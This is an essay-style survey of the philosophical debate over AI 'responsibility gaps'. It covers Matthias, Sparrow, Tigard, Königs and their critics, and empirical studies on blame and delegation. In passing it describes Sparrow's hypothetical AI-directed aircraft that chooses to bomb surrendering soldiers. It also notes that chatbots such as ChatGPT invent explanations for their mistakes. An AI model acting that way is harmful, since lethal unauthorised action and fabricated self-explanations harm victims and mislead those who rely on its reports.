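# Skeptics of the AI responsibility gap: Tigard, Königs and others

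## The claim of a responsibility gap and its first critics, 2004 to 2019

In the ethics of technology, a responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and its autonomy makes it unjust to hold anyone responsible. An autonomous system here is a machine that acts without step-by-step human instruction and takes particular actions that its makers and users cannot fully predict. Philosophers have argued since 2004 over whether such gaps exist. The skeptics include Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs. Some skeptics say there are no gaps, while others say that gaps are rarer than people fear, nothing new, or harmless.

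Suppose a self-driving car injures a bystander while its owner is sitting in the back. The engineers who trained the driving software never wrote a rule for what it did, and nobody at the company had seen it behave that way before. The bystander wants to know who is to blame.

Most accounts of responsibility set conditions on blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the usual ones. The person must have had some influence over what happened (the control condition) and must have known, or been in a position to know, what might happen (the knowledge condition). The person must also have acted freely, which nobody in this dispute doubts. The owner in the back seat seems to meet neither the control condition nor the knowledge condition. The engineers shaped the software, but they did not control this particular swerve.

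"Responsible" also has several senses, which the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguished and the 2024 survey article *Responsibility Gaps* sets out. An act is attributable to people when it reflects their character. People are answerable when they owe reasons for what happened, and accountable when others may blame or sanction them for it. Someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. For example, the car company may owe the bystander an explanation for putting the car on that street even if nobody at the company deserves blame.

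Blame normally requires fault. If someone rigged the car to hit the bystander, they acted with malice. If managers knew that the software misread people in dark coats and sold the car anyway to meet a deadline, they were reckless, because they knowingly took an unjustified risk. If the company didn't test the car at night, as any reasonable company would have, it was negligent, even if nobody there thought of the risk. The puzzling case is the one in which the company tested the car as thoroughly as anyone could ask and it still hit someone.

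Two people drive home equally drunk. A child runs in front of one of them and dies, and the other gets home safely. Most of us blame the first driver more, although the drivers differed only in things they couldn't control. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for the apparent fact that we rightly judge people partly for things beyond their control, such as how an act turned out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) contrasts this with the "Control Principle", which permits us to judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors within their control. Anyone who argues that people aren't responsible for what they can't control relies on that principle, which our everyday judgments of drivers already violate.

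The problem of "many hands" is a separate one, which arises when so many people contribute to a harm that nobody can say who is responsible for what. In the 1980s, for example, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients because of software errors, poor testing and overconfidence. This problem can arise without an autonomous machine, whereas a responsibility gap could arise even if one engineer had built an entire autonomous car.

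### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias named the problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He began with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the maker to the user. The user is responsible if a candle in normal use burns down the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, loses it in a hole. Society then absorbs the cost.

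Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since it left the factory. In another of his cases a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. The argument behind the cases goes like this:

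1. Learning machines change the rules they act on while they are in use.
2. So neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what such a machine will do in a given situation.
3. It is unjust to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control.
4. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which it is unjust to blame anyone.
5. Society must therefore either give up the machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or give up its traditional practice of blame in these cases.

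Most of the paper defends the first two steps. In a conventional program, every error is the programmer's, and someone can find and fix it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. If it keeps learning while in use, the designer has to permit mistakes, because the system can't learn without them. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program itself. The programmer turns from a coder into what Matthias calls a "creator of software organisms". This is the strongest part of the case, because it explains how a harmful error can occur without bad workmanship.

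Matthias defended the third step much less, and he answered some of the obvious objections to his conclusion in footnotes. One objection is that the manufacturer is responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings. He replied that there may have been no safer kind to sell. Another is that a doctor should check every diagnosis a cancer-detecting machine makes, but he noted that the machine is meant for places that have no such doctor. A third is that makers can predict errors statistically, knowing for instance that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance. He set this aside because a statistic is no guarantee against error. That reply seems inadequate, because the statistics on drunk driving are reason enough to blame people for it, even though nobody can say in advance which drunk driver will hit which child.

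Matthias himself later proposed a partly legal remedy. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he proposed five criteria for purely legal responsibility for machines. He also suggested that "quasi-responsibility", a way of ascribing responsibility to computers without treating them as persons, might handle the gap.

### Sparrow's three candidates

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked whom we should charge when the machine does it.

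Sparrow argues that the programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they disclosed the weapon's limits, responsibility passes to those who chose to use it. He adds that any system able to learn from experience will make choices its programmers never foresaw, and he compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home.

The commanding officer is a better candidate. Sparrow concedes that if "autonomous" meant only that the weapon is hard to predict, using it would be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who ordered the fire is responsible even when shells land off target. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, and that at some point it stops being fair to blame the officer for its choices.

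The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it makes sense to blame something only if it makes sense to punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to pity. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person's life at risk. For the foreseeable future, then, Sparrow thinks these weapons would resemble child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but don't understand enough to be held responsible themselves. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it.

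Matthias had rested his argument on unpredictability, but Sparrow concedes in discussing artillery that unpredictability alone does not clear the commander of responsibility. He thinks a stronger kind of autonomy does, though he admits that its significance "must remain somewhat mysterious". Readers who doubt that a self-driving car chooses anything in this stronger sense get no reason from Sparrow to think that it opens a responsibility gap.

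### The early denials

Some of the first critics rejected the premise that responsibility requires control. Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) collects several of these replies. Santoro and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that societies often assign responsibility without control. The clearest example is strict liability, a legal duty to pay for harm regardless of fault. Nagenborg and colleagues argued in the same year that answering for dangerous products is part of an engineer's professional duty. Strict liability gets an injured bystander's hospital bills paid, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame. Still, Matthias chose to treat moral responsibility and legal liability together, so the point does count against his argument as he wrote it.

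Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap may yet occur, but only if people choose to let it. People fund, design, license and buy machines, and at each stage they could decide otherwise. Johnson separates accepting a machine that nobody can control from accepting an arrangement in which nobody is responsible for it, two decisions that the gap argument treats as one. The public could accept the machine and still insist that its makers explain and justify what it does. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that technology makes the gap inevitable, but a weaker answer to Matthias. He complained that assigning the responsibility would be unjust, and people can choose unjust arrangements.

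In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) tried to show that there need be no injustice by examining what a commander controls. In his example, a commander sends out a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for a target. Himmelreich counts an outcome as under the commander's control if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur in any of them without that order. By that test, the commander does not control the deaths of these soldiers, since in a slightly different situation the drone might have bombed others, or nobody. But the commander does control whether a drone that may bomb someone is in the air, and so can be responsible for taking that risk.

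Himmelreich supports this with two cases. In the first, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random, and nobody would excuse the killer because the machine picked the victim. That killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, so the second case is a mountain rescue. The officer in charge sends rangers after an injured climber, knowing the danger, and the climber and a ranger die. The officer has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but may not deserve blame.

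The argument about the officer plausibly extends to the car company, which would owe the bystander an account of why the car was on the road. But someone who worries about missing blame can accept that the company is answerable and still object that, if it was careful and took a reasonable risk, it may not be blameworthy. Himmelreich also limits the claim to commanders who had a real choice not to deploy the weapon, and Matthias doubted that society as a whole has such a choice about learning machines.

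Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued that ordinary standards of fault cover most supposed gaps. In everyday morality, people can be at fault for a harm without having foreseen exactly what it would be. Someone who uses a machine without good reason is reckless if they know it may hurt people, and negligent if they don't know but should. Köhler and his colleagues also draw a comparison with dogs, which Vallor and Vierkant (2024) mention in *Find the Gap*. A dog is not a moral agent and nobody can predict exactly when it will bite, but we still hold people accountable for the bite.

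The three also defined a gap more strictly. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, they required that it seem fitting to hold someone to account to some degree, and that there be nobody whom it is fitting to hold to account to that degree. Under this definition, a pure accident need not leave a gap, even if the victim wants someone to blame. The survey treats a storm that wrecks a house, after everyone took reasonable precautions, in the same way.

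Negligence is hard to judge with a new machine, because it depends on what a careful person would have foreseen and people have little experience to draw on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing describes a programmer who released a worm, a self-copying program, onto the early internet and found that it spread far faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept that excuse now, but at the time it was harder to say whether he had been negligent. Ordinary standards of care probably cover more as people learn how a technology goes wrong.

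Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, used Sparrow's own example of child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Kony and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is likewise responsible for any harm the learner causes.

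They did accept a narrower gap, one of blame. Every engineered system has what they call a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be given its value, the cost of making it safer, and who suffers when it fails. A bridge may meet that level and still collapse in rain that comes once in 300 years, and then nobody is to blame. A malaria drug may be worth selling even if it makes one patient in 1,000 hallucinate, and the company may owe that patient compensation without having done wrong. An autonomous weapon might likewise meet its tolerance level while killing one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and the non-combatants' deaths would be tragic without being anyone's fault.

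For Simpson and Müller, the main question is therefore whether the risk is distributed fairly. The obvious objection is that a country with robots spares its own soldiers and leaves the danger to the other side's civilians, who never agreed to it. They respond by comparing the robots to a dam above a valley that floods. The dam adds a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before. So robots must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

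They consider how a policy distributes risk as well as how many lives it saves. If 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but it is objectionable because it makes one million people five times less safe than they were. By the same reasoning, a fleet of self-driving cars should lower the total number of injuries without putting any group of bystanders in greater danger than human drivers did. The experts they cite disagreed about whether robots would make war safer for civilians.

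### Safer machines, and Matthias in 2023

Johnson and Himmelreich both emphasize that somebody could have kept the unpredictable machine out of use. According to Vallor and Vierkant, the usual reply is that refusing every such machine would mean giving up machines that are safer overall. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because Johnson and Himmelreich said that someone is responsible for the decision to use the machine, not that using it is always wrong. A company whose cars injure fewer people than human drivers do has a good justification for that decision.

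The rejoinder has force when it comes to blame. If the car is safer, the risk was justified and the company was not reckless. If the company also tested the car properly, it was not negligent. The bystander is still hurt, though nobody has done anything wrong. Simpson and Müller would call this a permissible malfunction. Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" to describe just this kind of case.

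By 2023 his view had become gloomier and broader. In an interview for The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he said that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss" that nobody could currently stop. He also said that "AI is not our main problem". He thought societies had already drifted into a larger gap, and cited Apple's €13 billion tax dispute and chemical companies that had held off regulation of their products. This concedes something to the skeptics, because it means that harms can lack a responsible party even when no learning machine is involved. But he still disagreed with them. When asked whether an algorithm might spare doctors the burden of tragic choices, such as who gets a ventilator, he replied that this would be worse than rolling dice, because dice have no ideology.

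## Tigard's argument that there is no gap, 2020 to 2021, and the replies

Many of the early critics answered Matthias by pointing to someone who could bear the responsibility, such as the commander who sends out a drone. Daniel Tigard, an ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, went further and denied that the technology had created a gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard 2020), published online in July 2020 and in print the following year, argues against both pessimists, who want to scale back or ban autonomous systems, and optimists, who want to keep the systems and bridge the gap. Tigard thinks both camps are wrong to assume that the gap exists.

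His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Holding others responsible is a practice with several parts. We ask whether an act reflects someone's character, we demand reasons, and we blame or sanction.
2. We already adapt this practice to whomever we are dealing with, including children and adults who can't explain their own behaviour.
3. We can adapt it to harms caused by machines too, by asking different things of the machines and of the people behind them.
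4. So if one response to such a harm is out of place, others remain available, and no gap opens.

The idea of responsibility as a practice comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that theories of responsibility should start from the "reactive attitudes", the resentment, indignation and gratitude through which people hold one another responsible. In a passage that Vallor and Vierkant quote, Tigard calls responsibility "a dynamic enterprise wherein we interact with an immense range of individuals".

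In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) illustrates the argument with a news story from 2016 about a mother who said that a security robot at a Stanford shopping centre had injured her toddler. It makes little sense to say that the injury reflected the robot's character, though it might reflect the character of a manager who had ignored earlier complaints. The mother can also demand to know why the robot was there and why it didn't stop. The company owes her an answer, and a suitably designed robot might supply part of it. Finally, she can try to hold someone to account, both by asking whether the designers and operators were careless and by demanding that the robot do better in future.

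Tigard emphasizes the forward-looking aims of blame and punishment. He writes that when we tell people they have done wrong, or even punish them, it is "not necessarily because they deserve to suffer". Often we want them to learn from their mistakes. This is true of people, but with a robot, the engineers will have to make the improvement. A mechanic who replaces worn brakes also makes a car work better, and nobody would call that holding the car responsible. Vallor and Vierkant cite a similar comparison with asteroids, which don't become responsible agents just because someone can steer them away from Earth.

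Tigard supports the second step with two comparisons. One, which Köhler, Roughley and Sauer had already used, is with dog owners, whom we hold accountable for bites they couldn't have predicted. This shows that a harm can be unpredictable without everyone connected with it being excused. But we usually blame the owner because a dog that might bite should be on a leash. If a placid old dog slips a sound leash and bites someone for the first time, the owner may have to pay the doctor but has done little to deserve blame. A company that tested its car as thoroughly as anyone could ask is in much the same position.

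Tigard also compares AI systems with people who can't give their real reasons. A manager may turn down an applicant because of an unconscious bias and sincerely say that the reason was experience. Tigard points out that we have always demanded answers from people despite such failures. This is a good reply to the claim that a gap opens merely because nobody can read a neural network's reasons off its numerical weights. But the manager, unlike the network, can listen to the complaint, feel ashamed and try to be fairer next time.

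### How far machines can be responsible

In his companion articles, Tigard asks how much of our practice of holding people responsible could apply to machines themselves. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), which he wrote before the main paper but published after it, he responds to Sparrow's claim that blame makes sense only where punishment does. He notes that we fine corporations even though they are unlikely to respond as a remorseful person would. Sanctions might likewise correct a machine that learns, though he thinks they are less likely to work on one that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

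Tigard also concedes in the notes that theories justifying punishment by its consequences don't fully explain our attitudes and "might not properly distinguish wrongdoers from others". He accepts that his mechanisms for holding machines responsible fall short of the responsibility we ascribe to people. Matthias had asked whom it would be just to blame, and a sanction that works equally well on the guilty and the innocent doesn't answer that question.

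Tigard (2021) makes a more modest proposal in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*. A device is "technologically answerable" if it can recognise a person's demand for an answer and respond to it. If a home robot dims an elderly woman's lights and she asks why, it might reply that she sleeps better when the house gets dark at 19:00. A music app might disclose that a record label had paid for a recommendation. Neither answer describes the system's inner workings, which most users don't care about. Tigard mainly worries here that people will lose touch with a world run by devices they don't understand, so the answers could help even when nothing has gone wrong.

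He doesn't think such a device would be a moral agent or have reasons in the human sense, and he stops short of saying engineers ought to build it. The device's answers might also be false. Vallor and Vierkant observed in 2024 that systems such as ChatGPT often make things up when challenged to explain their mistakes.

In the same article, Tigard writes that it will be difficult to hold anyone or anything to account for technological harms, because "very often no one really *deserves*" responses such as punishment. This is close to what Matthias said. If Tigard still denies that there is a gap, he must think it is possible for no one to deserve blame for a harm without anything being missing.

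### Danaher's dilemma

The legal philosopher John Danaher, who thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome, reads Tigard this way. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he finds a dilemma in Tigard's main paper. If we can trace responsibility for a harm to a human, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then it was a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, so there is still no gap.

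Matthias could accept almost all of this, and to that extent the second half of the dilemma only restates his worry. Anyone who says that nobody is a fitting target of blame in some cases concedes that there are machine actions of the kind he described. He thought society might have to give up either the machines or the blame, and someone who tells the injured bystander that it was a mistake to look for a culprit gives up the blame.

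The dilemma also includes the claim that the bystander has lost nothing by this. Nobody thinks a storm opens a responsibility gap, and perhaps an accident with a carefully tested car is no different. But the car has replaced a human driver, and human drivers who hit people have often been drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Danaher describes the problem as this kind of change, where it may once have been possible to attribute a harm to a responsible agent and now it isn't. A society that switches to self-driving cars may have fewer deaths, with a larger share of them being nobody's fault. That could easily be a good trade, but the dilemma doesn't show that nothing was given up. It also doesn't answer Sparrow, who thinks that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, because that requirement isn't met if nobody is a fitting target.

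### The retribution gap

People may also keep looking for someone to blame even if philosophers conclude that the search is a mistake. In 2016 Danaher called the result a "retribution gap". As Kraaijeveld (2019) summarises the argument in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, people who see harm want to find and punish a culpable wrongdoer. Robots will cause more harm as they become more common and autonomous, but neither they nor their makers are likely to deserve punishment for it, so the desire to punish will have no appropriate target. Compensation wouldn't close this gap, because it may not satisfy someone who wants a wrongdoer punished.

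Danaher feared that people would then punish the wrong target. They might blame an engineer who had taken every precaution, or a manufacturer might exploit the confusion to shift blame onto the robot. If people's desire for punishment went unsatisfied often enough, they might also lose trust in the law.

Steven Kraaijeveld replies that our retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame. If so, the bystander's frustration is not evidence that a deserving target is missing, which helps Tigard. But the engineer is still in danger, since people can act on a mistaken desire as readily as on a sound one.

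Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people assign responsibility in a version of Sparrow's example. According to their 2023 draft, they recruited 398 people and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or weren't native speakers. Of these, 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

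All participants read about a General Smith who sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The researchers randomly told participants either that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods or that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were responsible for the deaths. The researchers asked about causal and moral responsibility separately so that participants would not conflate them.

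Participants were quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible, and they partly excused humans who worked with it. Earlier evidence was mixed. Shank and DeSanti found that people judged AI systems less harshly than humans for breaking moral norms, but several other studies found that people blamed machines at least as much as humans.

Kneer and Christen also conclude that responsibility gaps conflict with people's strong retributive inclinations. The evidence for that is less direct, because none of the five questions asked whether anyone should be punished, and Kneer and Christen note that theories of punishment may not fully carry over to blame. Also, in the story EMEX2 makes its own decisions, so we may not learn much from the answers about a car that misreads a dark coat.

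The finding about humans should especially worry the skeptics. Himmelreich says there is no gap because the commander is responsible for sending out the drone. But if the public blames the drone instead, a commander who deserves blame may escape it. Kneer and Christen make this point against anyone who denies the gap or thinks it can be closed.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

Whether the survey is evidence that EMEX2 really is responsible depends on an older disagreement, which Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think underlies much of this debate. On one view, facts about a person, such as what they knew and controlled, determine whether they are responsible, and our reactions are at best a guide to those facts. On the other, inspired by Strawson, our practices of holding people responsible make them responsible.

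Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by which view they seem to presuppose:

| View of responsibility | Accept a responsibility gap | Deny or doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible comes first | Sparrow, Heather Roff | Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Holding responsible comes first | nobody | Tigard, Mark Coeckelbergh |

They suggest that the sides have made little progress because each means something different by a gap. If responsibility requires control, a machine that nobody controls can leave a gap, but if responsibility depends on our practices, the same machine presents a practical problem about how to adjust those practices.

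This explains why Tigard and Matthias can disagree about the same accident. The sorting is rougher than it looks in the table, because Oimann and Tollon rely on each author's choice of words. They put Danaher among the doubters, although his retribution gap depends on harms for which nobody deserves blame. Tigard also says that few theorists hold either view in its extreme form and that most probably fall in between.

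An obvious problem for the practice-based view is that a practice can be wrong. If most people started blaming young children as they blame adults, the children wouldn't become blameworthy. Defenders of the view usually answer that a reaction must also be fitting, meaning there is the right kind of reason to feel it. Kneer and Christen's survey measures how willing people are to hold EMEX2 responsible, but even a larger sample couldn't show whether they have such a reason.

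Tigard also needs a standard for when blame is fitting, because he denies that machines are candidates for the kind of responsibility we ascribe to each other. If that standard requires that the person could have foreseen and prevented the harm, Matthias can repeat his argument in Tigard's own terms. Nobody at the careful car company could have foreseen the swerve, so blaming anyone there wouldn't be fitting.

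Oimann and Tollon think that Michael McKenna's "conversational" theory might reconcile the two sides, because it treats being responsible and holding responsible as dependent on each other. McKenna compares responsibility to an exchange in which someone acts, the injured person complains, and the first person then offers an excuse, a justification or an admission of wrongdoing. Tigard uses the same theory in his article on answerability. The theory gives the car company the clear role of explaining itself, but the company's explanation may be a perfectly good excuse.

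### Who can feel the blame

Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that gaps in knowledge and control are not unique to machines. Hunger, tiredness and unnoticed cues seem to influence our choices, although researchers dispute how well some of these findings replicate. If such gaps were enough to remove responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

Vallor and Vierkant object that Tigard never justifies the practice he describes. The writers he cites on implicit bias think it is a problem that we demand reasons from people who can't give them, and the fact that we still do it doesn't settle whether we should. Vallor and Vierkant's own justification is that the practice makes people more responsible. They compare being a responsible agent to being a good mountain biker, a skill that takes constant work, and they think we stay responsible partly through other people's anger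 and gratitude.

This helps to explain how someone can owe an answer without being at fault. If you borrow a friend's car and a passing driver damages it while it is parked, you still have to tell your friend what happened, and perhaps help with the police report. A careful car company could owe the bystander at least as much. Blame is harder to justify in this way. Blaming a company that had done nothing wrong might also make it more careful, but we would still think it unfair. Vallor and Vierkant reserve blame for those who design or use a system badly, so there is still no one to blame for the accident in which no one was careless.

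They also object that anger improves only people who are vulnerable to it, because they can feel shame or lose the trust of friends and colleagues. A machine isn't vulnerable in these ways, and the people behind it are often too far away for the victim's anger to reach them.

They illustrate this with a doctor who misses a diagnosis, leaving the patient permanently disabled, and who can't say why she missed it. Nobody doubts that she must answer to the patient. Now suppose that an autonomous system makes the same mistake. The medical professional involved works in a team with engineers and data scientists who have never met the patient, and only checks samples of the system's results. It isn't clear that any of them owes the patient an answer. But if one medic had invented, built and deployed the system alone, she would clearly have to answer to the patient, even though she might understand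 the error no better than the team did.

The difference comes from how the work is divided, and Vallor and Vierkant call what is missing a "vulnerability gap". They admit that this gap is a version of the problem of many hands and that corporations had it long before AI. This partly supports Tigard, who denied only that technology creates a gap of its own. But they think AI makes the problem worse by breaking jobs into pieces. For example, an airline desk agent may now be able to do little more for a stranded passenger than read out the booking system's output. The passenger can still get angry at the agent, but both of them know that this would be unfair.

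A hospital could give one doctor the duty to answer to every patient the system diagnoses and the power to have the system changed or withdrawn. Tigard's flexible practice allows for this arrangement. Patients would then have someone to talk to, but the doctor might not deserve blame for an error nobody could have caught.

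## Königs's two challenges of 2022 and the replies

Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, whereas Peter Königs, a philosopher at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, accepts that gaps may exist. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he sets two challenges for anyone who worries about them. They must say when gaps occur and explain why gaps would be a problem.

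Königs defines a responsibility gap as a case where an autonomous system does something for which nobody, including the system itself, is responsible, and the system's autonomy is the reason. A person is responsible in this sense if others could justly blame or praise them. The condition about autonomy excludes cases where something else is the reason nobody is responsible. If nobody has free will, for instance, then nobody is to blame for a car accident, whether or not the car drives itself.

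Some writers add a condition for a responsibility gap, that people must want someone to blame. Königs treats this condition as optional, since we can ask whether a gap matters even if nobody is angry about it. Himmelreich instead adds the condition that a human who did what the machine did would have been responsible. Königs objects that this depends on which human we imagine. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist may have been texting, or may have had an unforeseeable heart attack.

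### The negligent engineer

Königs imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle by herself, so the problem of many hands doesn't arise. Once she sends the vehicle off, she can't control it or predict exactly what it will do. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures some bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly responsible despite the vehicle's autonomy, because she was negligent, and that she would be even more clearly to blame if she had been reckless or malicious.

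Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice, and he calls this the plausibility constraint. Believers in gaps then face a dilemma. If they reject the constraint, they have to say that an engineer who neglected safety is blameless because her car drove itself, and Königs knows of no promising defence of that view. If they accept it, they have to identify conduct that would be blameworthy if a conventional machine caused the harm but is blameless because the machine was autonomous.

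Matthias's contrast between conventional programs and neural networks suggests an answer to Königs. Suppose two companies test their cars over the same number of miles, and each sells a car with a dangerous fault. One fault is a mistake in ordinary code, which the engineers could have found by reading the code and were careless to miss. The other is somewhere in a neural network, which nobody can read in that way, so its engineers may have had no way to do more. This looks like the kind of case Königs asked for, though it doesn't show how common such cases are or whether we should mind them.

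In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher holds that people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent, so ordinary negligence is not enough. Königs replies that if ordinary negligence never deserves blame, the engineer's excuse has nothing to do with the vehicle's autonomy, since she would be just as blameless if she had carelessly built a ladder. This reply protects Königs's definition, but the injured bystanders may still want to punish someone who doesn't deserve it, which was Danaher's main concern.

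In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, the philosopher Marc Champagne (2025) attacks the constraint itself. He argues that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot does, just as parents can't with their adult children. If such a robot spontaneously murdered people, he writes, it would make no difference whether the Taliban or Disney had built it. This is hard to accept because it would excuse someone who released the robot hoping that it would kill. Champagne also grants that an AI soldier will tend to pick the correct targets, so its makers do affect the odds. He thinks that only "free-will-like" autonomy creates gaps, and that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. The self-driving car that hits a bystander would then not be an example of a gap.

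Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), question a different assumption, that people can't be responsible for what they can't control. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but is responsible because he knew one was possible and chose to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann say the same of someone who uses a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon, since everyone knows roughly what kinds of accident these can cause.

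The example shows that losing control isn't always an excuse. But the driver is to blame because driving with that condition was an unreasonable risk. Every motorist knows that cars can hit cyclists, yet we don't blame a careful motorist for every collision. Someone who switches to a self-driving car because it is safer seems more like the careful motorist. Lauwaert and Oimann themselves accept that a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

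### An attempted proof

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that some groups of people and AI agents defeat any allocation of responsibility. Their proof concerns groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a diagnostic model might send its findings to a treatment model, whose recommendation a doctor reviews before sending updates back to the diagnostic model. Each member of the group, human or artificial, gets a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. The shares must satisfy four axioms:

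1. Only members whose actions affect the outcome get a share.
2. No member's share is larger than the probability that the outcome would occur, given what that member did and knew.
3. At least one member's share is above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

Three further assumptions are that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a part that follows human wishes and a part that doesn't, that members have some ability to foresee an outcome exactly when they have some effect on it, and that the feedback loop settles into a single stable state.

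The proof measures an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest such product in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee the loop's results with a probability above 1 − *A*, so the shares in a loop of *n* members can add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). This is less than the required total of 1 whenever *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.67 for three members. In an example about trading software, *A* is 0.7, so the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

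This doesn't meet Königs's first challenge, because the axioms leave out carelessness. The second axiom limits people's responsibility by what they actually knew, even if they should have known more. An engineer could therefore reduce her share of responsibility by never looking into the risks, which is the implausible side of Königs's dilemma.

The second and fourth axioms also conflict in cases without any machine. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. The driver's share can be at most 0.01, and nobody else is likely to make up the other 0.99. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate allocation always exists below their threshold, but this assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which is usually false for rare accidents. Their simulation of 3,000 groups confirms that their program matches their equations but, as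 they acknowledge, doesn't test the model on real systems.

Skeptics would reject the fourth axiom anyway, because it requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, even the collapse of the well-built bridge in Simpson and Müller's example.

### Would people stop taking care?

The most natural worry about responsibility gaps is that people have less reason to be careful if nobody can justly hold them responsible. Königs divides this worry into three because blame, punishment and the duty to pay compensation can each discourage harm.

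His main reply is the same for all three. The plausibility constraint means that a gap could excuse only people who had already taken care, never the careless or malicious people we want to discourage. So it is still fair to blame the negligent engineer, make her pay for the injuries and punish her.

He adds that it might be just to demand compensation even from blameless people, as under strict liability. He also suggests that punishing careless behaviour as a deterrent might be justifiable even if the behaviour weren't blameworthy. This second suggestion is much more controversial, but his main reply doesn't depend on it.

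The main reply is only as good as people's ability to tell carelessness from bad luck. Königs admits it is hard to say how much care a new and unpredictable technology requires, and he expects we will sometimes blame careful people and excuse careless ones. He doesn't count this as a responsibility gap, because someone may well be responsible even though we can't tell. But managers deciding whether to pay for another month of testing may care mainly about whether anyone could show they had been negligent, and if nobody could, being at fault would hardly deter them from skipping the tests.

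Lauwaert and Oimann argue that we can prevent harm without holding anyone responsible. If a hiring algorithm ignores every application from a woman, a programmer may be able to fix it without anyone being punished. This is true, but someone still has to be willing to pay for the fix.

There is also experimental evidence that people behave worse when they act through machines, even when they would clearly deserve blame. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls. For each roll, participants earned the number they reported in cents, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program.

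| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose the examples on which to train the program | about 50% |
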